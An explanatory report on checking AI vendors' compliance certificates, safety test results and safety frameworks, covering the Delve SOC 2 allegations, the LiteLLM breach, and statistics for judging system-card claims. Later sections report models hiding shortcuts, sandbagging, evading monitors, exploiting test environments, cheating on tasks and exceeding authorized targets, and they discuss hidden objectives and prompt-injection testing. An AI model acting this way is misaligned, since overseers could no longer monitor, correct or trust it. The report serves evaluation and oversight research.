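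One of the reference controls has a company define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and which criteria it will use. Heron's maker could satisfy this by requiring each new version to refuse at least 95 of the 100 requests in its test set, or by requiring only 60. An auditor could check that the company had applied either criterion. The standard sets no minimum, though a very low threshold might still cause trouble if it contradicted the company's own policy or risk assessment.

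The standard sets no failure rate because it applies equally to a hospital that uses software to read scans, a bank that scores loan applications and a company that trains chatbots, and no single rate would make sense for all of them. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, likewise does not specify how long a washing machine has to last.

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification companies do the audits, usually in two stages. They first review the audited company's documents, then check whether it follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, assess the certification companies. In 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on the competence of those who audit AI management systems. Google and Anthropic received their first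 certificates before that standard was published, but certifiers already had to meet general rules for auditing management systems.

### How to look up a certificate

Unlike a SOC 2 report, an accredited ISO certificate can often be confirmed without the vendor's help. A buyer can do it in four steps:

1. Find the company's legal name, the standard, the certificate number and the name of the certifier on the portal or in the vendor's announcement.
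2. Look up the certifier in the accreditation body's online directory, and make sure that its accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001. A firm may have accreditation for information security only.
3. Search for the vendor in the certifier's own directory or in IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates, and check that the certificate is still valid.
4. Compare the scope with the product on offer. A certificate for one cloud service does not automatically include a new consumer app from the same company.

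Anthropic, for example, named Schellman Compliance as its certifier, and ANAB accredits Schellman, so a reader knows which directories to search. A missing entry does not prove a certificate is fake, because certifiers upload the records and can be late.

If the databases aren't enough, the buyer can write to the certifier. International rules require certifiers to confirm a certificate's status and scope on request, except in unusual cases such as a security risk. A buyer who can find out who the certifier is can ask for the scope this way when a portal keeps it behind a request form, as Mistral's did for its ISO 27001 certificate.

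Outsiders can mostly check whether an ISO certificate exists and what it covers, but not the audit findings or the evidence behind them. SOC 2 has no comparable register. A buyer can look up an accountant's license with a state board, but the AICPA keeps no public list of SOC 2 reports that would let the buyer confirm a particular one is genuine.

### The Delve case

In 2026 a dispute over Delve raised the question of whether some SOC 2 reports were based on any real examination. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Dozens of firms offer such tools, which can save a lot of work, for instance by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems so that an accountant doesn't need dozens of screenshots. Most of these firms can't sign the reports because they aren't accounting firms, so many refer their customers to accountants in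 their own networks.

Some accountants had complained about this arrangement before the Delve case. In February 2026, Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some high-volume firms produced their reports from a template. O'Brien said "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the client's logo changed. O'Brien did not name the firms. Schellman competes with cheaper auditors, so it has a commercial reason to criticize them. The tool vendors replied that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

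The following month, anonymous Delve customers writing as DeepDelver published a long accusation, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). They allege that the company produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and that accounting firms then signed the reports without a real examination. They say they began investigating after an email told hundreds of customers that a publicly accessible Google spreadsheet had exposed their confidential audit reports.

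The main evidence is DeepDelver's comparison of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, which found 493 nearly identical, including their grammatical errors and nonsensical descriptions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The group also alleged that draft reports contained test procedures and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

DeepDelver also describes in detail being a Delve customer. Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped its price to $6,000 with an ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test included. Its software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened and a ready-made list of ten risks. It also let the customer publish a complete trust page before doing any of the work, and the page listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that had not been carried out. DeepDelver admits that the customer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because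 nobody had time to rewrite them, so by this account the customer was partly responsible for what outsiders read.

Delve denied the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve said that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It described the supposedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. Accorp, one of the two audit firms that DeepDelver says handled nearly all recent Delve clients, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

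Delve's point about templates deserves some weight. METR's report also contains wording that looks standard, and nobody has accused METR or its auditor of faking anything. METR says that it alone operates the platform, internally, but one control is about notifying customers of changes through a website. Another passage refers to a "period" of a single day. Small companies that use the same cloud services and compliance software will naturally have similar controls, and their reports will describe them in similar words.

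But templates explain much less if the conclusions were written before the evidence arrived. An accountant can reuse a paragraph about encryption for a hundred clients, but has to check each client's encryption separately. The number of similar reports doesn't show whether anyone made those checks. Stronger evidence would be drafts with dates showing when the conclusions were written and when the clients uploaded their material. If those dates are as DeepDelver describes, it is hard to see how the reports could reflect independent examinations.

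### LiteLLM and the lawsuits

In March 2026, soon after the accusations appeared, attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets programs use many different AI models through one connection. This was a supply-chain attack, meaning that the attackers tampered with one component to reach the companies that installed it. LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, had used Delve for its certifications.

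One of those companies was Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that supplies training data and works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a major breach. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that the attack affected thousands of firms and that Meta halted its work with Mercor.

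The LiteLLM breach showed that many companies depended on LiteLLM's security, and a customer who relied on its earlier certification had good reason to ask how thorough the audit had been. The evidence does not establish that a fake audit led to the breach. The allegations about Delve are unproven. Companies with excellent audits also suffer attacks, and a genuine examination of LiteLLM might have missed the weakness that the attackers used.

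LiteLLM announced in March that it would recertify without waiting for a verdict, and it later posted a notice that the work was complete. According to the notice, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, the company used Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and an independent auditor validated the result. Customers can get the report through LiteLLM's trust center. The notice does not name the auditor, which a wary customer would now want to know.

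Workers whose data Mercor held have sued the company. One of the lawsuits also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve as defendants and mentions the whistleblower's allegations, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Others are narrower; *Deboni v. Mercor.io Corporation*, filed in federal court in California on April 1, 2026, names only Mercor, according to Compliance Hub. A complaint contains only one side's claims, so these cases do not yet establish whether Delve's reports were genuine. If the case against Delve goes far enough, Delve may have to hand over drafts and correspondence that would help settle the question.

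### What the accountants have done since

Public reports do not confirm that any regulator has acted against Delve. The clearest response has come from the AICPA, which oversees a peer review program. Accounting firms in the program must have another accountant review their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025).

In May 2026 the AICPA alerted peer reviewers to risks in SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a problem very similar to the Delve case, though it does not mention Delve. Some firms' reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures because the accountants did not adapt the work to each client. The AICPA calls such examinations "nonconforming", meaning they fail to meet professional standards in some material respect.

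The alert also changes how reviewers look for the problem. The AICPA acknowledged that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When reviewers see warning signs, such as an examination finished implausibly fast, they may pick several files, often about five, and compare them with one another and with earlier years' reports. O'Brien had suggested a similar comparison in February. A firm that fails may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work.

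This guidance makes Delve's defense less reassuring for its customers. If independent auditors were responsible for the opinions, as Delve says, they had to tailor their work to each client. If DeepDelver is also right that the reports were identical, the auditors would have a lot to explain.

From June 1 the AICPA also planned to contact reviewers early if they were due to review firms that do SOC 2 work. It sends specialists to recheck some reviews. These are improvements, but they depend on a review that happens every three years, and a busy firm can sign hundreds of reports in between. Auditors also still have business ties to tool providers. KPMG warns companies to consider whether an auditor with such ties is still independent, and cites undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats.

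The case supports only a limited lesson, that confidentiality makes SOC 2 reports hard to compare. Each Delve customer could show its report to a buyer who accepted the terms, and the buyer could read all of it, but could not tell from a single report that hundreds of others had the same sentences. A large buyer with many reports on file might have noticed, and O'Brien had evidently seen enough of them elsewhere to recognize a pattern. Most readers could compare reports only after the leak. This holds whether or not the accusations are true, since Delve's defenders also needed the leak to have any chance of showing that the similarities were innocent.

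Publishing every SOC 2 report in full might give attackers some help. Companies could more safely publish only details such as the auditor's name, the opinion, the scope, the dates and the number of exceptions. Researchers could then see which audit firms sign implausibly many reports and which never record an exception. METR's decision to publish everything suggests that at least some companies could go further.

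### What a sound audit establishes

A careful Type 2 examination still establishes that a licensed accountant, who can lose that license, tested specific controls on a specific system over a specific period. That is much better than a questionnaire the vendor's own staff filled in. Customers can also judge a report's quality to some extent. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, suggests asking whether the report seems tailored to the system, whether the controls fit the industry's risks, and whether the tests fit the controls. Customers can also look into the accounting firm's size, experience and peer-review results.

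An honest audit can have some indirect value for model safety. If the system description from Heron's maker covers the servers that hold the model's weights, a Type 2 report gives some evidence that only authorized people could copy the weights. If the description covers the process for releasing new versions, the accountant can check that somebody approved each release and that nobody bypassed the procedure. But the report would not show whether the person who approved Heron 3.2 had seen good or bad test results.

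The system description is therefore the first thing to read in an AI vendor's report, before the opinion. A report on a company's chat service may leave out the computers used to train its models, just as METR's leaves out its developers' test environments. A buyer worried about stolen weights should ask whether the report covers the place where they are stored.

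## Published safety test results and who can repeat them

AI developers publish most of their evidence about a model's behavior in its system card, which is far more informative than anything on a trust portal. But customers can repeat only some of the tests, and many of the percentages come without the details readers need to judge them.

### What the cards contain

OpenAI publishes its system cards on its *Deployment safety* site, along with addenda for smaller changes, such as an October 2026 update to two GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate sections on biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

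The developers include unfavorable results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and was less honest under pressure. During an outside partner's test, the model also exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company gains little by inventing such admissions, so they are probably true, and they make the rest of the card more believable.

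OpenAI also keeps a change log. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. Without the log, outsiders could waste a lot of time trying to reproduce a score that OpenAI no longer believed.

### Following one number back

The Astra card includes a score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. An email might tell an AI assistant to forward its user's files to a stranger. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood such attacks 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, which is presumably GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

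An outsider would have to match what OpenAI did at six steps to repeat the measurement. The table compares what OpenAI discloses alongside the number with what someone with an ordinary paid account could do.

| Step | What OpenAI discloses beside the number | What a paying customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The name GPT-6 Astra, without an exact version | Test the version on sale, which may differ |
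| Prompts | The attacks come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker; no examples | Write new attacks, but not rerun the originals |
| Tools and settings | Nothing about which tools the model had or how long it could reason | Guess at a typical setup |
| Number of attempts | No count | Choose a number |
| Grader | A "defender success rate", without the rule for success | Write a rule, which may be stricter or looser |
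| Aggregation | An average over queries to the model | Calculate the same average on other attacks |

OpenAI introduced this family of tests in the GPT-5.6 system card, so readers can look there for more of the method. But nobody outside the company could reproduce the 99.79% score from the passage that reports it. If a customer's own attacks worked 5% of the time, OpenAI could reply that they were different attacks. Only an appointed assessor can therefore check the exact score, although anyone can check the looser claim that Astra resists most injections.

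The choice of attacker could matter a lot because OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red and then tests them with GPT-Red's evaluations. A model might learn to resist one attacker's methods while remaining vulnerable to another's. OpenAI addressed this problem in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, by taking half the prompts in its fixed set from an attacker it had kept out of training. It mentions no such precaution where it reports the 99.79% result. It did run a separate test with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks, and that test is a better check for this problem.

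Averaging over queries can also understate the risk to a customer facing a persistent attacker. If each query had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 queries, and an even chance after about 330. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and an attack that has failed once will often fail again. For its jailbreak tests with longer conversations, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a fixed budget.

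Settings can change a test result without anyone noticing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives extra safety instructions. A customer who sent the same requests through the API without those instructions could get worse answers and wrongly accuse Anthropic of exaggerating.

OpenAI could fill several of these gaps in one paragraph by stating the exact version tested, the number of attacks and the rule for counting an attack as successful. These details would help an attacker very little.

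### Tests that customers cannot repeat

Even a fully documented test can be impossible for customers to repeat, because many question sets are private. There are good reasons to keep them private. A model that saw the answers in training will score well whatever its real ability, and detailed questions about making pathogens could help people who want to make them. But an outsider without the questions can only write similar ones, and if the scores then differ, nobody can tell whether the model or the questions caused the difference.

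Other tests require experts as well as questions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet graders have so far given no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. To repeat the trial, an outsider would need to recruit similar participants and graders and get permission to use the less restricted model.

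Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remained below the company's second threshold for biological danger, but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what score would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, and it is serious for outsiders because they could not rerun the trial. If Anthropic had named a score in advance, readers could at least have compared the published result with it.

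Developers also test models with the safeguards removed, to learn what someone who got around the safeguards could do. Anthropic describes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which it uses in some tests and never gives to customers. In other tests it uses either Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, or Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, and it notes which one it used. In the introduction, Anthropic describes Mythos's safeguards as relaxed in certain areas, but in the passage on evaluations it describes Mythos as having "no safeguards". Someone trying to repeat a Mythos result would need to know which description is right.

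The same arrangement continued with the next models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a customer's tests can miss. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received several unreleased versions of the model from OpenAI in October 2026 and asked them to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them with the filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

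The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout. Customers see only the product with its filters on, so their tests would have given the same perfect score whether or not OpenAI had fixed the underlying model. The weakness still mattered because, as SecureBio points out, an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI can disable them for trusted users.

An ordinary customer also can't reproduce SecureBio's capability scores. The first model version it tested scored about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so a customer whose questions trigger the filters would get a different result.

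Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid some of these problems because an outsider can keep an exact copy and run it without the developer's filters. But their documentation is often poor. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. But the safety sections often consisted of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no test method and no account of when the safeguards fail. Outsiders can therefore test the exact version of these models, but they often have no published result to compare with their own.

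### What a clean result rules out

When a developer reports no failures, the number of trials determines how much this shows. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

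Take the natural logarithm of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20, and would fail about 10,000 of a million similar tasks from customers.

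OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, reports results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI built the test after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra did so "in 0% of cases". OpenAI does not give the number of cases beside the claim. With no failures in 100 cases, Astra's true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and with none in 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%.

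The evidence that Astra did better than Sol is much stronger than the evidence that Astra's failure rate is zero. Even with only ten trials, a model that failed 48% of the time would have no failures in about one of every 700 sets of ten. So Astra almost certainly did better than Sol on this test, provided that OpenAI tested both in the same way. That is uncertain, because OpenAI specifies that Sol had no production safeguards but does not specify this for Astra.

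The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and typical of real use. Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and runs each of them ten times. If the model behaves almost identically each time it runs the same scenario, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. A system card should therefore give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

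### How many trials it takes to contradict a developer

An outsider who doubts a published failure rate needs enough trials to show that bad luck is unlikely to explain the failures they find. Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary chatbot, reports that a certain attack works 0.5% of the time. The outsider could count the claim as contradicted if a true rate of 0.5% would produce so many failures less than 5% of the time. The table shows roughly how many trials would give the outsider an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

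| Heron's true failure rate | Trials needed | Failures that contradict the 0.5% claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 2 or more |
| 2% | 340 | 5 or more |
| 1% | 1,800 | 15 or more |

An outsider can easily expose a gross exaggeration, but detecting a claim that is wrong by a factor of two takes far more work. In 1,800 trials, the outsider would expect about nine failures if Heron's maker were right and about 18 if the true failure rate were double the claimed one, and would have to tell those two results apart.

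Repeating a test made up of simple questions is affordable. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. A short exchange with 500 tokens each way would cost about 2.4 cents, so 1,800 of them would cost about $43. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

Testing agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, is much more expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the cost of running that model on the firm's own capability tests at $26.54 per task. At that price, 60 trials would cost about $1,600, and 1,800 trials about $48,000. A university group might easily find the smaller sum, but few customers would spend the larger one to check a single percentage.

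The outsider also needs to know how many trials the developer ran. If Heron's 0.5% came from one failure in 200 trials, the developer's data are compatible with a true rate above 2%. An outsider who measured 2% would show that the published number was imprecise, but not that anyone had misreported it. A developer that omits the number of trials, intentionally or not, makes its claim harder to refute.

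### How often the details are missing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three annual editions, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, got 14 each. The scores measure disclosure, not safety, so IBM's 95 does not mean its models behave better than other companies' models.

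Wan and colleagues checked whether each company had released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to reproduce its evaluations of capabilities, risks and safeguards. They found that companies test their main models extensively but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, meaning how much of a test was already in the model's training data. A reader therefore can't tell how far a high score reflects ability rather than memory.

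The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and its drop in 2025 is partly due to a change in the questions. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding one on train-test overlap, among others, and scored a different group of companies. Every company submitted a report in 2024, but in 2025 Wan and colleagues gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. The companies that prepared their own reports that year scored considerably higher. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, although its overall score was among the best. The ranking within 2025 is more reliable than the trend across years.

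A larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps in individual results. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers, model cards and company blogs. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or maximum answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

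For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had published a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Reuel and colleagues collected some of their data automatically, and some settings missing from their database may appear in the original publications. Even so, such frequent disagreement is a good reason not to rely on one laboratory's result.

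In 2025 researchers proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, which begins with tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it explain in their model reports what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Explaining the effect on decisions would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing threshold. In a comparison of reporting tools, Reuel and colleagues list STREAM as partly covering what a report should contain. It does not supply a database of test runs or continuously monitor what developers publish. A developer could therefore follow STREAM closely and still leave outsiders without the test questions or the model version, though outsiders would have a much better idea of what was missing.

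### When outsiders measure for themselves

Outsiders who can't repeat a developer's test can design their own. In early December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

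These figures are very useful to a buyer because one organization ran the same scenarios on competing models, a comparison that no developer's own card can fully replace. The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but whether the small ones could be depends on the number of runs. If each model had 250 runs, 0.8% would be two runs, and Astra's true rate could be over 2%. Twenty-five scenarios also cannot represent everything an agent might do at work. Gray Swan is also not fully independent of the companies it ranks, since it worked with OpenAI on the prompt-injection tests.

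ARC Prize, the organization behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, has shown how much the setup can change a score. In November 2026 it verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so which company appears to be ahead depends on the setup used.

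Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The adapted setup better shows what the model can do with suitable tools, and the standard one allows a fairer comparison. These scores measure reasoning, not safety, but a safety score could depend on the setup in the same way, and readers would not know unless somebody published both results. OpenAI had announced 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A reader who saw only that number could not have guessed that a later model would score about 30 points lower on the standard setup.

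Outsiders cannot check some of the most informative disclosures. In October 2026 Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which describes a mistake in a training run. Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

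Only Google, or an assessor with access to its training records, could confirm these numbers. They are still believable, because Google had little to gain by inventing its own mistake and the result fits OpenAI's earlier finding that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" leads it to hide its intent. The episode also shows that test results can mislead, since anyone who had counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a great improvement in safety.

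### Can tests show that a model has no hidden objective?

Models that hide their shortcuts make it unclear how much any behavioral test can establish. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective.

A tester can prove that Heron is able to write malware by getting it to write working malware once. The claim that Heron has no hidden objective is much broader, because it covers every situation Heron could encounter, including those in which there is good evidence that nobody is watching.

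If an innocent model and a perfect concealer would both pass every safety test, passing cannot show which one a model is. More trials do not help, because the rule of three assumes that the trials are typical of real use, which is false if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Ten thousand trials without a failure would put a tight limit on Heron's failure rate in tests but no limit on its failure rate elsewhere.

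But this holds only if the concealment is nearly perfect. Suppose a model with a hidden objective recognizes 99% of tests and reveals the objective in the rest. By the same arithmetic as before, 300 varied tests have about a 95% chance of catching it. A long clean record is therefore real evidence against a model that conceals its objective clumsily, but much weaker evidence against one that almost always recognizes a test, or one whose objective affects its behavior only under a rare condition that testers never think to create.

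AI companies have partly measured how well current models could conceal an objective. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its reasoning and completing covert side tasks. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

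These findings are mostly about ability and do not show that Astra has anything to hide. OpenAI says its own findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Still, the findings make the assumption of a perfect concealer less far-fetched for Astra than for a model that could not keep a secret when told to.

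Deliberate underperformance also affects the dangerous-capability tests in system cards. When a developer reports that a model scored too low to be dangerous, it is claiming that the model lacks a capability. If Heron correctly answered fewer than 20% of the questions in a biology test, it may have lacked the knowledge or held back. Seth and Sankarapu therefore include limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that tests of behavior cannot verify.

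Developers can make it harder for models to hide misbehavior by studying them on real work. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found that it got around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and had no independent goal. A model is less likely to treat an ordinary coding job as a test, so this evidence is stronger than results from many more artificial scenarios would be. But customers cannot repeat these studies, and a model that hid its misbehavior for long enough could still pass.

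Measuring whether models recognize tests is difficult too. OpenAI counts the cases in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI revised the Astra card to emphasize that the count covers only what the model writes down. A model could therefore have a low count even if it often recognized tests without writing about them.

Researchers could in principle look for hidden objectives in a model's internal workings instead. This requires access to the weights, which customers of Claude and GPT do not have, and Seth and Sankarapu consider the methods too immature to settle the question on their own. For now, a developer can reasonably claim that extensive tests found no sign of a hidden objective, but that evidence does not establish that the model has none. OpenAI conceded something similar in the September 9 revision, adding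 that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

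## Safety frameworks and undisclosed changes to them

A developer publishes its safety framework before testing a model and writes the system card afterward. A framework could therefore set a threshold in advance, which Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's biology trial. Outsiders can hold a developer to its framework only if the wording is precise and they notice when the developer changes it.

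### Threshold, test and consequence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI describes two capability levels, High and Critical, and lists what it must do when a model reaches them. The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

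In cybersecurity, a model crosses the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. No single test measures this, so OpenAI uses substitutes. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, it used professional hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks for the model to break into. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests.

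At the High level, OpenAI must strengthen its security and add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. It must also add safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before using it on a large scale inside the company.

OpenAI still has a lot of discretion. It considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level, and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. A less cautious company could have read the same results as falling short of High. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue the claim in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

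### Numbers and discretion

xAI's framework used to contain a limit that almost anyone could test. xAI's criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. On June 30, 2026, xAI replaced this with a "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that it applies to each risk, with a margin of security, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their frameworks, prints both versions.

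The old limit was very lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have met it. But an outsider who ran MASK on Grok and measured 60% could have shown that xAI was breaking its own rule. Under the new wording, the same result would not show a violation, because xAI decides how much risk is acceptable and how wide the margin should be. The new criterion covers more risks and may be stricter in practice, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

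The table compares this change with three others from Zhu's study.

| Developer and date of change | Earlier wording | Later wording | Who could check the earlier wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | Risk is "acceptable", with a margin of security | Anyone with access to the model |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | An appointed assessor, roughly |
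| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | A risk report every three to six months | An appointed assessor |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improving the framework every six months | Discuss it at least every twelve months | An appointed assessor |

DeepMind's "2x" was of limited use to outsiders because it was just an example, and only someone with access to the company's research could have estimated the speedup. It still gave assessors a figure to dispute. DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened", but the sentence that had included "2x" also came to cover fewer models. The old threshold covered a model that "can" accelerate AI development or has already done so, and the new one covers only a model that has already done so.

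Anthropic's change made its compliance easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether a risk report came out on time, while effective compute is an internal measure. But a fixed schedule does not respond to a sudden jump in capability.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven of them had issued more than one numbered or dated version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu compared 12 of these pairs commitment by commitment in a table of 710 rows. Each row shows what happened to one commitment from the old version, or records one added in the new version.

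A commitment is any statement that the developer will do something, however weakly worded. Zhu calls a change material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu does not count rewording or renumbering as material.

For each material change, Zhu asked what a person would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. If the person would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction, the change is *announced*. If the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction or substance of the change, the change is *partially announced*. Otherwise it is *silent*. The silent revision rate has two forms:

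strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

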